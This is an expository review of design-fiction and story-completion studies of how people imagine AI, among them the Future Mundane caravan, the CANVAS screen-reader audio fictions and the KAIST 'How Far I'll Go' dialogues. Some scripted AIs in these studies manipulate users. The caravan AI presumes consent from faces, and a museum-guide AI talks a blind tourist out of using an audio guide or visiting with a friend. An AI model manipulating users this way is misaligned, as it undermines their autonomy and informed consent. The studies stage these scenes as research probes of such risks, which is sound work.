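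### What a written ending adds to an interview

Liao and Muller used "The Nanny Bot" in both interviews and writing exercises. In interviews, they could keep asking why, and people explained their reasons and which values came first. People who wrote were more willing to continue past the decision and describe life with the robot afterwards. Someone who writes about the next six months with a strict robot has to go beyond stating that preference and decide how Ariel reacts, and may find that they no longer like the choice.

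Stories also make it easier to express views that people would be embarrassed to admit, because, as Clarke and colleagues point out, a writer can always say it was only a story. They cite a study in which 203 people completed a story about meeting a fat therapist. Many people, if asked directly, would politely deny that a therapist's weight mattered to them. The skin colour option in "The Nanny Bot" is just as awkward to discuss face to face, and people may be more honest about it in a written ending.

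A disadvantage is that researchers can't ask participants what they meant once the stories are finished. Stories also vary greatly in quality. Some participants ignore the topic altogether, and Clarke and colleagues report published studies with stories as short as three words. They advise testing an opening on a few people first, because researchers can't correct it once the stories start arriving.

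### How far the opening fixes the ending

An opening can fix more than the setting. Cambre's team ended every opening with "The voice assistant...", so the assistant always acted first, which may have encouraged stories where it takes charge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the home opening ended the same way and led to only one story in which the assistant was a manager. The team suspects that asking for a name led people to treat the assistant as a person, and in 88 of the stories it had a human-sounding name.

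The choice of main character may matter even more. Kollig and Fiesler (2026), in *''If it helps then it doesn't matter''*, asked 163 people to finish stories about a socially vulnerable person talking to a companion chatbot, which offers emotional support. The participants did not use such chatbots and were uninterested, resistant or disenchanted. Even so, they mostly wrote positive or neutral outcomes, because they sympathised with the character and wished them well. Similarly, the drivers in Kiro's focus group approved of a talking car companion for lonely people but not for themselves.

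The shift from gloomy endings in 2019 to milder ones in 2026 therefore doesn't show that people have warmed to AI. The 2026 participants had a lonely person to care about, while the 2019 participants knew little about Sam beyond the name. The two studies also used different technologies and recruited different people.

Background information can also influence what participants write. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), respondents wrote scenarios about the effects of chatbots after reading a description of what chatbots can do and where they fall short, including on privacy, accuracy and bias. A respondent who then wrote about a privacy leak may already have been worried about it or may have got the idea from the description.

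The most direct way to measure an opening's influence is to change one detail and compare the stories, as Kitzinger and Powell did with Claire and John. In a study of AI, the obvious change is to replace the AI with a person. Half the participants could write about a phone assistant that accepts a sister's invitation without asking its owner, and half about a human secretary who does the same. If both sets of stories ended in a family quarrel, the quarrel would have little to do with AI. Cambre's team put a voice assistant in every opening, so some of the dark stories about meetings may reflect people's views of meetings rather than of voice assistants.

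### The writer's own view or a film's

In one of the robot workshops, a student called Nathan set his autobiography in the year 252525, although the instructions described a robot shared by neighbours in a much nearer future. In his story, humanity has put down several robot uprisings, and he is a private investigator who tracks down rogue machines. A ragged woman walks into his office on a rainy night. The hunt for rogue machines comes from *Blade Runner*, and the rest comes from detective films. The story shows that Nathan knows these films and enjoyed the exercise, but it's poor evidence of what he expects from robots.

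Samuel, in the same workshop, wrote that depression would become a serious problem as people saw less of each other, and that robots might fill the gap. He started from his own observation that people no longer walk around the neighbourhood because they prefer to drive. When participants give a reason from their own lives, it is a fairly good sign that the view is their own.

Small details that the plot doesn't need can be informative too. Cheon and colleagues cite the literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan, who observed that people imagine fictional worlds to be as similar as possible to the one they know. One student invented a photo-taking drone that people could borrow from a booth and that emailed them their photos in a zip file. She probably gave the zip file little thought, so it shows what she takes for granted more clearly than the drone does.

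A familiar plot can still express a sincere opinion, and asking the writer is the surest way to find out. In one of the voice-assistant stories, a tyrannical female assistant fires a man for arriving ten minutes late. Cambre and colleagues read it as a dystopia, but when asked, the writer said they would "definitely" like to live in that world: "Women ruling the world, men in fear. Sounds perfect." The writer may have been joking, but without the follow-up question the researchers would have counted the story as a warning about AI. They could also have asked each writer whether their story reminded them of a film or book.

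Some researchers don't need to separate participants' own beliefs from borrowed plots. Braun, Clarke and colleagues explain in *Story completion methods in qualitative research* that what a researcher can claim depends on whether they treat stories as evidence of psychological truths, social perceptions or social constructions, meaning the shared ways in which a culture describes something. For someone studying shared ideas about AI, a borrowed plot is a finding. Cambre's team takes this position and warns that its stories don't necessarily express anyone's real beliefs or predictions. Liao and Muller, however, suggest building the values found in stories into AI systems as constraints or preferences, which makes sense only if the people who wrote the stories actually hold those values.

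Borrowing from existing stories causes less confusion when everyone does it openly, because readers who know the original can see what each writer kept and changed. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI is Magic* describes a workshop where participants sat among wands, swords and witch hats and used magical worlds from literature, such as that of *The Lord of the Rings*, to write short fiction about the ethics of AI.

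Now that chatbots are common, a participant's story can also come from a chatbot trained on thousands of plots. *My Future with My Chatbot* told respondents not to use AI, disabled copying and pasting in the text box, and asked them to confirm that they had written the scenario themselves. Respondents could still have retyped a chatbot's answer.

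## A caravan that stages an ordinary evening with AI

Researchers from Nottingham, Lancaster and the BBC fitted out a small teardrop caravan, called the Future Mundane caravan, as a living room. Visitors sat on a sofa while an AI appeared to scan their faces, work out what sort of people they were and choose a television drama to suit them. They had to respond to whatever the AI did, whereas someone writing a story about a voice assistant decides what it does. *Design Fiction as Breaching Experiment* (Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, 2024) describes the installation and argues that it brings out expectations that people hold but can't easily put into words.

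The caravan grew out of the Living Room of the Future, an installation that several British galleries had shown. Coulton, Lindley and colleagues explain in *Experiencing the Future Mundane* that the earlier room used object-based media, which breaks a programme into parts that software can recombine for each audience. The team wanted the caravan to reach people who don't visit galleries. At a little over five square metres, it had about half the room's floor space, but it needed no internet connection and the team could tow it to a café.

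### A visit, in order

Crabtree's team published a transcript of the first seven minutes, which it put together from three visits. Up to three people at a time came into a warmly lit room with a sofa, books, a potted plant, a fan and a large television. Then they noticed a sign about AI in the room and another about facial recognition. According to cards on the shelf, the system would delete their personal data afterwards, but the AI would keep what it had learnt from them.

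After a countdown on the screen, a male voice modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, thanked the visitors for waiting. It promised them a personal experience and asked whether they ever worried about what people do with their data. When they said they did, the AI assured them that their data would stay in the room and that they were in control.

A robotic arm came out of a cupboard under the television and pointed a camera at one of the visitors. Her face appeared on the screen with a scanning pattern over it. She and her companion thought the pattern was a loop, but she still said, "OK, my privacy has been compromised." The AI claimed to see from their faces that they disliked its voice, and tried several others. It then concluded from their "generally agreeable features" that they consented to further profiling. One visitor began to object, the other said yes, and the AI went ahead.

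The AI told the visitors that they were suckers for a romantic story. It also claimed to have compared a face profile with a health service database and found a medium to high risk of heart disease within ten years. The visitors laughed and blamed the result on a pizza. To withdraw their consent, they had to hold their thumbs up, which normally means yes, and they had to check with each other what the AI had asked.

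Next the AI demonstrated the room by turning the windows from opaque to clear and back, running the fan and changing the colour of the lights. A printer produced a receipt for the visitors to sign. One visitor didn't want to "sign for that heart disease thing", but signed when her companion pressed her.

People talked during the drama, *A Few Moments*, much as they would at home, wondering where they had seen an actor before. The lighting changed with each scene, and the fan blew on the viewers when wind blew the main character's hair. Captions showed when the system was collecting or using data. At the end, the printer listed the ways the viewers' data had supposedly shaped what they saw.

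### What worked and what the team staged

The windows, lights, fan, printer and robotic arm all worked, but there was no AI, facial recognition or profiling. Members of the team stood outside, watched and listened through a hidden feed, and triggered each effect by hand. They used a version of Twine, a free tool for writing branching stories, adapted to control the devices as well as the plot. HCI researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, because people secretly operate a system that seems to run itself.

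The team did not tell visitors about this, even afterwards. Some visitors suspected it anyway, finding the experience random or mocked up, or thinking that somebody was behind the AI. Others found the AI more human than they had expected. Crabtree's team reports that nobody took the experience for a mere work of fiction, which is hard to reconcile with the visitors who called it staged or a kind of theatre. Lancaster University's web page about the exhibit, *Paul Coulton, Matt Pilling*, mentions a mixture of real and fictional products, but lists facial recognition and user profiles "gathered from the internet" without identifying them as fictional.

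Kiro's focus group at least learned the truth at the end of the session. The caravan team's silence is harder to defend because of the heart-disease warning. The AI delivered it as a joke, but a visitor who took it seriously would have gone home without learning that nobody had checked any database.

### Breaching experiments

The theory behind the caravan comes from Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist who studied how people make sense of everyday situations. He argued that they rely on "background expectancies", assumptions so familiar that people act on them without noticing. Someone can walk down a crowded street without bumping into anyone, yet have little to say about the rules they followed. Researchers therefore learn little by asking people what they expect.

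Garfinkel's solution was the breaching experiment, which disturbs an ordinary situation to expose what people take for granted in it. In the best-known example, his students insisted that friends and acquaintances explain clear remarks. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then answered angrily that a flat tyre is a flat tyre and that the question was crazy. Twenty-three students reported 25 such conversations, all with similar results.

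The anger showed that people expect a listener to fill in what they leave unsaid, and treat one who won't as badly behaved. If an interviewer had asked the woman beforehand what she expected of a conversation, she would probably not have said that nobody should ask her to define a flat tyre.

HCI researchers had used breaching experiments for about twenty years before the caravan, usually to unsettle people. Crabtree and colleagues think this misses the point, because Garfinkel's experiments did not always cause trouble. When students behaved like lodgers in their own homes, some families were furious, but others took it as a joke or assumed the student wanted a favour. When 67 students offered shops much less than the asking price, many were surprised to find they could haggle and planned to do it again. The shop staff did not get angry, but the students still learned that they had been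 taking fixed prices for granted.

The team therefore keeps two parts of Garfinkel's procedure. Researchers start with a familiar scene, then "impugn", or question, what everybody knows about how it works. Design fiction already puts future technology into familiar scenes, but it does not usually challenge the assumptions behind them. For example, a story about a phone assistant that only answers faster would leave those assumptions intact. If the assistant instead told its owner's sister that the owner finds her tiring, the story would quickly show what people expect of someone who speaks for them.

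In the caravan, the team disturbed the familiar scene of watching television by showing what smart devices normally hide. *Experiencing mundane AI futures* (Pilling, Coulton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Vizio televisions, which collected 100 billion data points a day about viewing habits without their owners' knowledge until this became public in 2016. The caravan's signs, captions, robotic arm and receipts showed visitors this kind of collection as it supposedly happened. The team also kept the devices close to ones people already know, a principle it calls contiguity, so that visitors would judge the room as a living room rather than a spaceship.

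### What visitors expected of the room

The team interviewed 50 visitors in 2023. Thirty saw the caravan over three days in May at Media City in Salford, a centre of British television production, and 20 over two days in June at the Bath Digital Festival. They included media workers, technology developers, students and people on a day out. The team interviewed each person or group for about 15 minutes straight after their visit. The questions covered what people thought of the experience, whether they would want it at home and whether they would need to control it.

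The researchers used what Garfinkel called the documentary method of interpretation, rather than thematic analysis. In this method, an analyst treats a remark as a sign of an underlying pattern of reasoning, then uses that pattern to interpret the remark and others like it. The team kept to topics that visitors had raised. It published no counts, though it reports that the "vast majority" were not inclined to have such a system at home.

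Visitors were not surprised that a television might use their data. They assumed that companies already tracked nearly everything they did, and some said they had "given up the fight". One called it part of "the covenant we have now". But they were not resigned to a living room that monitored their faces and chose their programmes. Several worried less about the data being collected than about who would end up with it, since one company can buy another. One visitor would share data with the devices that tailored the experience but not with anyone else.

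A visitor in Salford liked the idea "as long as the AI was mine and not the company's". Another imagined a sort of concierge that would serve them better the more it knew. People wanted data collection to stay off until they turned it on for each source, and they wanted to be able to make the system forget them. One pointed out that nobody wants the pornography they watch to affect their recommendations on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. Not everyone wanted to supervise the system constantly. Another visitor would happily stop deciding about the lights after choosing some settings.

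Visitors also wanted to see what the system was recording at the time and to find out later why it had chosen something. One loved the receipt and wanted more detail about how the AI had analysed their mood. No mood analysis had taken place, so this reaction can show that people enjoy an explanation, but not that they can tell whether it is true. Some visitors wanted trusted groups to vet these services. The team could not settle whether a regulator, a public broadcaster or both should do this.

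People would probably have said much of this without visiting a caravan, because complaints about data and control are common in interviews about smart devices. One answer, like the flat tyre, drew attention to something people normally take for granted. A visitor objected to personalised drama because "I'm interested in watching the same show and discussing that with someone". Viewers normally assume that a friend who watched the same programme saw the same ending. Few would think to list this among the things they want from a television, and it gives broadcasters a reason for caution unrelated to privacy.

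### Acting in a fiction and talking about one

Crabtree's team distrusts methods that predict behaviour from attitudes and intentions, because people often don't do what they planned when the situation arises. In *On Speculative Enactments*, Elsden, Chatting and colleagues (2017) go further and argue that researchers should study people acting in an imagined situation where their actions have real consequences.

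Their clearest example is Metadating, a speed-dating event they ran in December 2014 to explore how people might one day present themselves through personal data. Eleven single people filled in profiles by hand with data about themselves, then swapped them on 28 four-minute dates. Everybody knew that it was research and that no such dating service existed, but the dates were real, so people had good reason to choose their data carefully, joke about it and defend it. One couple who met there began a long-term relationship. The recordings are evidence of how people use data to make an impression, even if no one ever launches such a service.

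What people did in the caravan had much smaller consequences. HawkEye's participants at least had three weeks to become attached to Annie, while the caravan's visitors could walk away from the AI after one film. Elsden and colleagues criticise staged scenarios in which participants are arguably "playing along", and some of the caravan transcript reads that way. For example, when the AI says a visitor likes romantic stories, the reply is "how did it know!"

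An earlier trial shows how misleading such behaviour can be. The team took the caravan to the World Museum in Liverpool for two days in August 2021, as part of an exhibition about AI. All 75 participants agreed to let the system collect their data. If they said no, the AI warned them that they would have a lesser experience, or that they would miss the video but could leave through the gift shop. The researchers deliberately offered a poor choice to show how little choice many real consent forms offer. Pilling and colleagues suggest the setting or the persuasive voice might explain the result. The setting alone seems enough to explain it, since people who have come to see an exhibit will usually agree to see it and have little reason to think a museum will misuse their facial data.

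The behaviour of the people in Liverpool suggested no objection to the system, but the interviews two years later suggested that most people would refuse to have it at home. The visitors and the questions were different, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that what people do inside a fiction is more truthful than what they say about it. Here the interviews are probably the better guide to people's views, because the interviewees had nothing to lose by refusing.

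Garfinkel's results also suggest that it matters whether people see through the staging. In one experiment, 28 medical students assessed a boorish interview candidate and were then falsely told that more than forty other assessors, including six psychiatrists, disagreed with them. Only seven students reacted dramatically. Some of the others had suspected a deception from the start or treated it as an experiment, and did not change their opinions. A visitor who thinks of the caravan as theatre can likewise stay calm about the robotic arm.

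Some behaviour is informative even if visitors know they are at an exhibit. The two who had to ask each other what a raised thumb meant were really confused, and the same instruction might confuse them at home. Another visitor joked about nodding off and then apologised to the AI for being rude, which suggests that a voice can prompt ordinary politeness even from someone who thinks it "listens but doesn't understand". But the team's main findings come from the interviews, and a transcript assembled from three visits can't show how often visitors behaved in these ways.

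The interviews have a different weakness because the script was designed to make people uncomfortable. No manufacturer would have a television diagnose heart disease or send out a robotic arm to look at its customers. A real product would more likely collect data as quietly as the Vizio sets did, and people who rejected the caravan's AI might buy that product without hesitation. Their refusals are therefore poor evidence of future sales, but they indicate what buyers might object to if they knew what the product was doing.

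The team did not ask the same questions of people who had only read a description of adaptive television, so nobody knows how much the caravan added. If passers-by outside the café had read a description and also brought up the pleasure of discussing a programme that everyone had seen, the description would have drawn out that response as well as the caravan and its robotic arm did.

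## Audio fictions: a storytelling game and an imagined talking screen reader

An audio fiction is a design fiction presented as recorded sound, usually a dialogue between a person and an imagined assistant. It needs far less equipment than staging an evening with an imagined AI, for which the caravan team had to build a room and hide people outside it. A11y Paradise's *Audio Fiction* lists its elements as description, dialogue and sound effects. Players of a Taiwanese board game make up the stories and record them, while researchers in an American study wrote the dialogues and played them to blind and low-vision people. Korean researchers later used audio fictions for *How Far I'll Go* (2025), which is about living with conversational AI ten years in the future.

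### The rules of Once Upon a Future

Once Upon a Future is a game about a smart factory, a factory full of connected devices. Its designers had noticed that most design fictions rely on pictures or text, and wanted to find out what sound could do. *Listening is Believing* (Chung and Liang, 2021) describes the game and what players remembered of it a year later.

A game has four acts. Each begins with an Opening card, which hints at when the story takes place, and a Location card, which shows where. When a player puts one of these cards on a device in the middle of the board, a chip in the card starts a sound. Some Opening cards play breaking-news music, while Location cards play background noise. The players then take turns continuing the story, using Tech cards, which describe emerging technologies, Event cards, which suggest things that could happen in a factory, and Murmur slips, which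 carry short colloquial remarks meant to get people talking. Whoever plays the Ending card has to sum up the act on a recorder called AudioRecap, which holds three minutes of speech. Each game produces four short recordings.

The designers based their sounds on radio drama. Radio producers use some sounds because the audience will recognise them at once, such as Big Ben for London. The news music works this way, so players know that something urgent has happened and have to decide what. Other sounds create an atmosphere and leave its meaning open. The sound for an unmanned spacecraft was an echo with a steady ventilation hum, and a few players associated it with the inside of a character's mind.

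### Asking players again a year later

The team ran three one-hour workshops in October 2017. In discussions straight afterwards, players talked mostly about the stories, the game and its pictures, and mentioned the sound only as an effect. Chung and Liang therefore interviewed five players again in December 2018. The team chose these five because they had recorded their stories with enthusiasm. They came from two workshops with 13 players in total, all researchers at a centre for connected devices at National Taiwan University.

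Each interview lasted an hour and a half to two hours and had five stages. The interviewer first gave only a short introduction to the game, to see what people remembered unaided. He then played the sounds from the act that the person had summed up, followed by the person's own recording. After that, he showed them the cards from that act, and finally photographs of the workshop.

Most of the five had forgotten the details, and one could not remember the rules. But several recalled the news music, especially an alarm-like effect in the third act. The background noise had made less of an impression, and three doubted that it had kept them engaged. Two had taken it for ordinary room noise.

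Players had more to say when they heard the sounds again. One imagined a fully automated place because a noise stayed at a constant pitch. Another heard an unknown being, perhaps not human, doing something on purpose. Combinations of sound and picture suggested other stories. A card showing a training centre, together with a peaceful background, led one player to imagine everyone there watching television series instead of paying attention to the meeting. Another player was confused when news music that sounded like a fire alarm played over the sounds of a leisure room. The designers valued this clash as a source of stories.

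### What the recordings brought back

The players' own recordings had the strongest effect. In one story, a company monitors an employee in the toilet, and his artificial body parts fight for his data privacy. The man who had recorded it said the twists came from taking turns, because each new player could give the artificial eye a different purpose. When he heard it again, he thought of more plots and products. A woman who had told a story about a brainwave device for working in bed found it "very ridiculous but reasonable". The technical details made it feel real to her, and she began to imagine how people might use it.

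Another woman said that all the details came back to her as she listened. Her story now seemed reasonable to her, and she suspected this was because it resembled a film she had seen. She said that when she had to improvise, she often reused the most memorable scenes from films and novels. Nathan's detective story in the robot workshops also borrowed from films, but here the borrowing seems to have made an imagined future more believable to its inventor. Listeners may therefore find a fiction plausible more because it is familiar than because of any judgement about technology.

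Chung and Liang conclude that sound stimulated the players' imagination better than pictures did. Two players suggested a version of the game without pictures, although a third thought the cards and the sounds worked best together. The photographs didn't help any of the players much, and one woman complained that they forced her to make up a different story.

The comparison favored the recordings, though, because they contained the stories, while the photographs only showed the session in which people told them. A written transcript of each recording would have been a better comparison because it would have had the same plot without the voice. The interviewer also played the sounds before showing the cards, and then asked how the cards compared with what people had heard. Chung and Liang warn that other players might not share these personal experiences. With only five participants, all enthusiasts,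 the study gives good reasons to try sound but can't show that it works better than text.

The recordings are also hard to use as evidence of what any one person expects. The player with the recorder had to condense what six or seven people had said and sometimes forgot parts of it, and the others interrupted with corrections or rival endings. One player found the stories too scattered for a good discussion. Researchers who want to compare people's reactions to the same imagined AI need to write the fiction themselves and play everyone the same recording.

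### What screen readers do

A screen reader is software that turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille, so that blind and low-vision people can use computers and phones. Sighted people can glance around a page in any direction, but a screen reader arranges the page's items in a single sequence, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *How Screen Readers Shape User Interactions* (2022). The user moves through this sequence with a cursor, usually by pressing keys. On a restaurant's website, they might pass the logo, a login link, a search box and ten menu categories before reaching the first dish.

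Experienced screen reader users know many shortcuts and often listen at speeds that most sighted people could not follow. But these skills take time to develop. A blind software developer who had used screen readers for 14 years wrote for AFB (2023) that learning to use one well can feel daunting.

Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are easier to start using than screen readers but much less thorough. For *VERSE* (2019), researchers surveyed 53 blind people who used both to search the web. Voice assistants could not read past the first few sentences of an article or list other search results. Screen readers were less convenient, but they gave people fine control and let them read in depth. The researchers then built a voice assistant with some of a screen reader's abilities and tested it with 12 blind users.

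A more ambitious idea was an assistant that could discuss anything on any screen. A speaker on Living Blindfully, a podcast for blind listeners, hoped that fast AI would let people "query the screen" instead of working through it in order. In *Speaking with My Screen Reader*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2023) studied what blind and low-vision people would expect of such an assistant, and whether it should behave like a person.

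### Writing and voicing CANVAS

The team began by interviewing ten blind and low-vision people, aged 20 to 60, about how they used screen readers and voice assistants. But the interviews stalled when the topic turned to a hypothetical assistant that would do both jobs. Much the same problem had led Noortman's team to make HawkEye.

Phutane and colleagues therefore invented CANVAS, short for Conversational Assistance for NonVisual Access to Screens, and recorded two- to three-minute dialogues in which fictional people used it. They generated the assistant's voice with AI text-to-speech so that listeners could tell it from the human user's. The distinct voice helps because audio has no speaker labels to look back at.

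Blind participants could also have read a written script with their own screen readers, but every line would have come out in the screen reader's usual voice, and a joke would have sounded much like a warning. A recording lets researchers decide how the assistant sounds. The kitchen slip about the sister's phone call leaves open whether the assistant accepted her invitation warmly or coldly, but researchers would have to choose a tone to record it with an actor or a speech generator.

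CANVAS took on a different role in each recording. To give the roles distinct tones, the team used a framework from the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use websites. The framework describes tone of voice on four scales: humor, formality, respect and enthusiasm. The table lists each role's tone, with an example of how the role might say that dinner is late. The examples are invented, not taken from the recordings.

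| Role | Tone | How it might report a late food order |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Funny, casual, irreverent | "Your noodles are late again. Time to dump that restaurant." |
| Butler | Neutral, formal, respectful | "I'm afraid your order will be twenty minutes late. Shall I contact the restaurant?" |
| Expert | Serious, formal, detailed | "The driver is 2.4 kilometres away. Your order should arrive at 7:20 instead of 7:00." |
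| Caregiver | Serious, neutral, mindful | "Dinner will be twenty minutes late, and you skipped lunch. You may want a snack." |

An assistant's manner is hard to change without changing what it does. In these lines, the Expert gives more information than the others, the Caregiver has kept track of the user's meals, and only the Butler asks for instructions. The team deliberately gave the roles different levels of control, detail and personalisation.

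Each role also had its own setting. In the four recordings, CANVAS helped with email and social media at home, a medical website, a food order on public transport, and health readings from a smartwatch outdoors. Listeners heard a wide range of uses in about ten minutes, and the settings reminded them that people use screens where strangers can overhear.

### Which roles listeners preferred

Fourteen blind and low-vision people, aged 30 to 58, listened to and discussed the recordings. Most thought conversation would improve their experience of using a screen reader. Six preferred the Butler and five the Caregiver, and they praised these roles as polite, empathetic and caring. Eight liked the Friend least. Some enjoyed its humour, but others called it "bossy", "overbearing" and "dictatorial".

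With only 14 listeners, the Butler's lead over the Caregiver could easily be due to chance. If everyone had chosen a favourite at random, at least one of the four roles would have received six or more votes about 44% of the time. The dislike of the Friend is harder to attribute to chance. If everyone had chosen a least favourite at random, at least one role would have received eight or more votes only about 4% of the time.

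It is less clear what people disliked about the Friend. "Bossy" and "dictatorial" are odd complaints about a casual tone, and suggest that listeners objected to the assistant taking charge. They might have liked a funny assistant much better if it had waited for instructions. Phutane has raised a related concern, that AI companions for disabled people may offer help nobody asked for. Five people liked the Caregiver best, even though this concern would make it the riskiest role, since looking after someone easily turns into deciding for them. Perhaps it sounded considerate, or they welcomed some attention with its task.

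The study can't separate these explanations, because each role came with its own setting. Someone may want a companion to show concern about their health but find the same concern irritating when they are ordering food. They may also prefer one recording because it involves a task they struggle with every day. A vote for the Butler reflects its tone, level of control and errand together, so it doesn't show that a screen reader should generally behave like a butler.

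Researchers could separate the effect of role from that of setting by recording all 16 combinations. Each listener would still hear only four, covering every role and every setting once, and the pairings would vary between listeners. If the Friend ranked last whether it was reading email or ordering food, the role would be the likely cause. Making 16 versions would be expensive with staged rooms or printed products, but with audio the team would mainly have to rewrite the scripts and regenerate the assistant's lines.

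### Three levels of control

Designers can learn more from the listeners' comments on control than from the votes, because the comments are about what any such assistant should let people do. Phutane and colleagues sorted these comments into three levels.

At the lowest level, people wanted to move the cursor themselves and know exactly where it was. Someone ordering food would want to be certain they were on the button for the second dish and not the third. The middle level concerns how the assistant represents the screen, such as whether it reads out all forty dishes or summarises them. At the highest level, people hand the assistant a whole multi-step task, such as ordering their usual meal.

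Each level has its own risks. An assistant that summarises the menu as "mostly noodles, from nine dollars" may leave out the dish the person would have chosen, and they would have no reason to look for it. If it places the whole order, it might accept a substitute or pay for faster delivery. People who can still move through the page item by item can check both the summary and the order. A conversational assistant that replaced the cursor would take away that ability, even if it saved them time.

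Listeners also wanted CANVAS to learn from their behaviour and adapt to their moods, while keeping the manual settings that screen readers already offer, including speech rate, voice and how much the software reads out. These wishes can conflict, for example if the assistant slows down because a user sounds tired, overriding the fast speech rate they had set. Listeners would probably have had to hear this happen in a recording before they could say whether the setting or the adaptation should take priority.

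Some of the listeners' most enthusiastic comments were about the idea of asking questions about pictures. Web pages and social media posts often include alt text, a written description that a screen reader reads out in place of an image. Alt text is fixed, so a person who hears "two people on a beach" can't ask who they are or whether they look happy. Listeners also wanted to hear about font sizes, colours and layout, which would help them work with sighted colleagues, who might ask them to fix "the red heading on the left".

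### Privacy and a personable assistant

The listeners cared a great deal about privacy and consent. They thought a personable assistant suited some tasks, but for others they wanted the impersonal screen reader, operated by hand. An assistant that behaves like a person can make people feel that somebody else is in the room. Given the same bank statement, a conventional screen reader only reads it out, whereas an assistant with a personality might remark on the overdraft, remember it and bring it up later during an unrelated task.

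The caravan's visitors worried mostly about which company would hold their data. CANVAS's listeners would still have a privacy concern even if no data left the device, because their concern also depends on what the assistant does in front of them with what it knows. Designers could partly address this by letting people turn off the conversation for a particular task and return to the ordinary screen reader.

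### Comparing CANVAS with a working assistant

Blind people can now have some of these conversations with real systems. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how blind people controlled an assistant that answers spoken or written questions about images. In one laboratory task, a participant adjusted how much detail the assistant gave so it would focus on finding a snack box.

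Some of the participants' wishes match what CANVAS's listeners had asked for three years earlier. They wanted to change the amount of detail on demand, with a "hurry mode" when they were short of time, and they wanted the system to remember their preferences between sessions. On these points, the audio fictions revealed needs that people still had when they used a working product.

Other requests came from using a camera. Participants wanted help aiming it, and directions relative to their own bodies instead of the edges of the picture. *Say It My Way* also reports that their trust varied by task. It was high for clear descriptions, low for locating things under time pressure, and very low for reading medication labels, where they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. A scriptwriter could have CANVAS misread a label, but would have to think of the mistake and decide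 whether the fictional user notices it. People using the real assistant had to judge for themselves whether it had read the label correctly.

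## An audio probe about living with conversational AI ten years ahead

Phutane and colleagues used their CANVAS recordings to learn how a talking screen reader should behave. *How Far I'll Go*, by Jeanne Choi, Dasom Choi and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST, is about conversational AI more generally, meaning AI that people talk or write to in ordinary language. The researchers wanted to know what kind of life people with visual impairments hope to live with it. They played 14 people two recorded dialogues set about ten years ahead and interviewed them about their own futures.

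### Interviews before the fiction

Choi's team recruited the 14 participants through a welfare centre for people with visual impairments. Eleven were blind and three had low vision, meaning some usable sight. Four had been visually impaired since birth, and the others became impaired later. Six were in their thirties and the rest were 50 or older. Half worked as massage therapists, one of the few occupations generally open to blind people in Korea. All 14 already used ChatGPT.

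The team first interviewed everyone over Zoom about how they used AI, what they hoped for and feared from it, and how they had coped with their impairment. They asked those who had lost their sight whether AI would have helped them at the time. The researchers then grouped similar answers together, a method called affinity diagramming, and found 84 subthemes. Every participant said that getting around independently was difficult now and that help with it was a main hope for future AI. Many also spoke about how few jobs they could get.

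The researchers also interviewed three experts: the leader of a rehabilitation team, a teacher of conversational AI and someone who worked in the AI industry. These experts and a novelist later commented on drafts of the dialogues.

### A future society built from a list

To decide what the dialogues' world would be like, the team used the first three steps of American futurist Peter Schwartz's eight-step method for writing scenarios. It first chose a central question: how people with visual impairments might use conversational AI in the future. It then listed what bears directly on that question, such as welfare centres, rehabilitation training and assistive technology. Finally, it listed wider changes in society that might influence the answer.

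| Field | Changes the team assumed |
|---|---|
| Social | Better attitudes towards people with visual impairments, more public information about vision loss, and more trust in AI among the people themselves |
| Technological | Better language processing, text recognition and computer vision, and more accessible products |
| Economic | Larger welfare budgets, more investment in AI and a wider choice of jobs |
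| Environmental | More accessible infrastructure, such as kiosks and bus stops |
| Political | Stronger welfare policies and support from institutions |

Every change on this list is an improvement. In the later steps of Schwartz's method, planners rank such changes by how uncertain they are and build contrasting futures from the most uncertain ones. Choi's team stopped before those steps and wrote a single future, in which discrimination is rare and voice technology works almost perfectly. The written description of this future sets it in 2045, but participants heard that the dialogues were set about ten years ahead. The dialogues mention no year, so the mismatch probably had little effect.

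### A museum in Paris and a presentation at work

In the museum dialogue, which lasts 4 minutes and 6 seconds, a blind tourist visits the Musée de l'Orangerie with only the AI. The AI brings up the ticket and gives directions to the entrance. It says there are five stairs seven steps ahead, about as high as the ones at the tourist's home. Inside, it notices a sign asking for quiet and suggests earphones. It guides the tourist to a painting of water lilies and asks what scene the title brings to mind, then describes the flowers, a willow and the colours. It also mentions that another visitor, whom it names, once felt a lively morning energy in the painting.

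The policy dialogue lasts 2 minutes and 46 seconds. A blind policy planner is preparing to present a scheme that would give teenagers free access to paid AI services. The AI checks a pie chart and makes four images for the slides. The day before the presentation, the planner asks how to answer people who object online, and the AI replies that the planner has reached the monthly usage limit and must upgrade. The planner pays, and the sound fades out as the AI begins its answer. The presentation goes well.

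The team made both characters totally blind because someone with low vision might rely on the AI less. It chose the museum because everyone had talked about getting around, and the office because participants and experts had both brought up employment.

### The listener's own name

The team produced both voices with a Korean text-to-speech service. They matched the gender of the user's voice to each listener's and had the AI address the user by the listener's name. Actors would have had to record 14 different names. Participants said that hearing their names, and the comparison with the stairs at home, drew them into the story.

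Listeners also hear the AI persuade a tourist with their own name to rely on it instead of the alternatives. When the tourist thinks about renting an audio guide, the AI asks, "Do you really need one when you have me?" and the tourist gives in. After the visit, the tourist would like to come back with a friend who knows about art. The AI replies that it needs no plane ticket or passport and already knows the tourist's personal details, and the tourist agrees again. The team wrote these lines to suggest the risk of relying on AI too much, which participants had often mentioned in the first interviews.

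Each dialogue ends with a question from the AI that the listener has to answer as the character, which gives them a chance to disagree. In the museum dialogue, the AI says that the tourist can stay with it forever and asks, "doesn't that sound wonderful?" In the policy dialogue, it asks what has been the best part of three years of working together. Both questions invite a grateful answer, but a listener who felt manipulated could refuse to give one.

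Participants enjoyed replying and said it made them think harder about the situation. The paper doesn't include their replies, which might have shown who noticed that the AI was discouraging them from seeing a friend. It also reports no reaction to the usage limit, though someone who depends on an AI to get around could find it much more serious than the planner did.

### Listening, answering and coding

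Participants listened to the two dialogues in random order in a quiet, closed room. After each one, they gave their reply, then said what they had liked most and least and how they had felt. After both dialogues, the interviewer asked what they would change about these futures and what benefits and risks they saw. They also had to imagine 2050, with even better technology, and say what job they would have and what they would do if they could move around freely.

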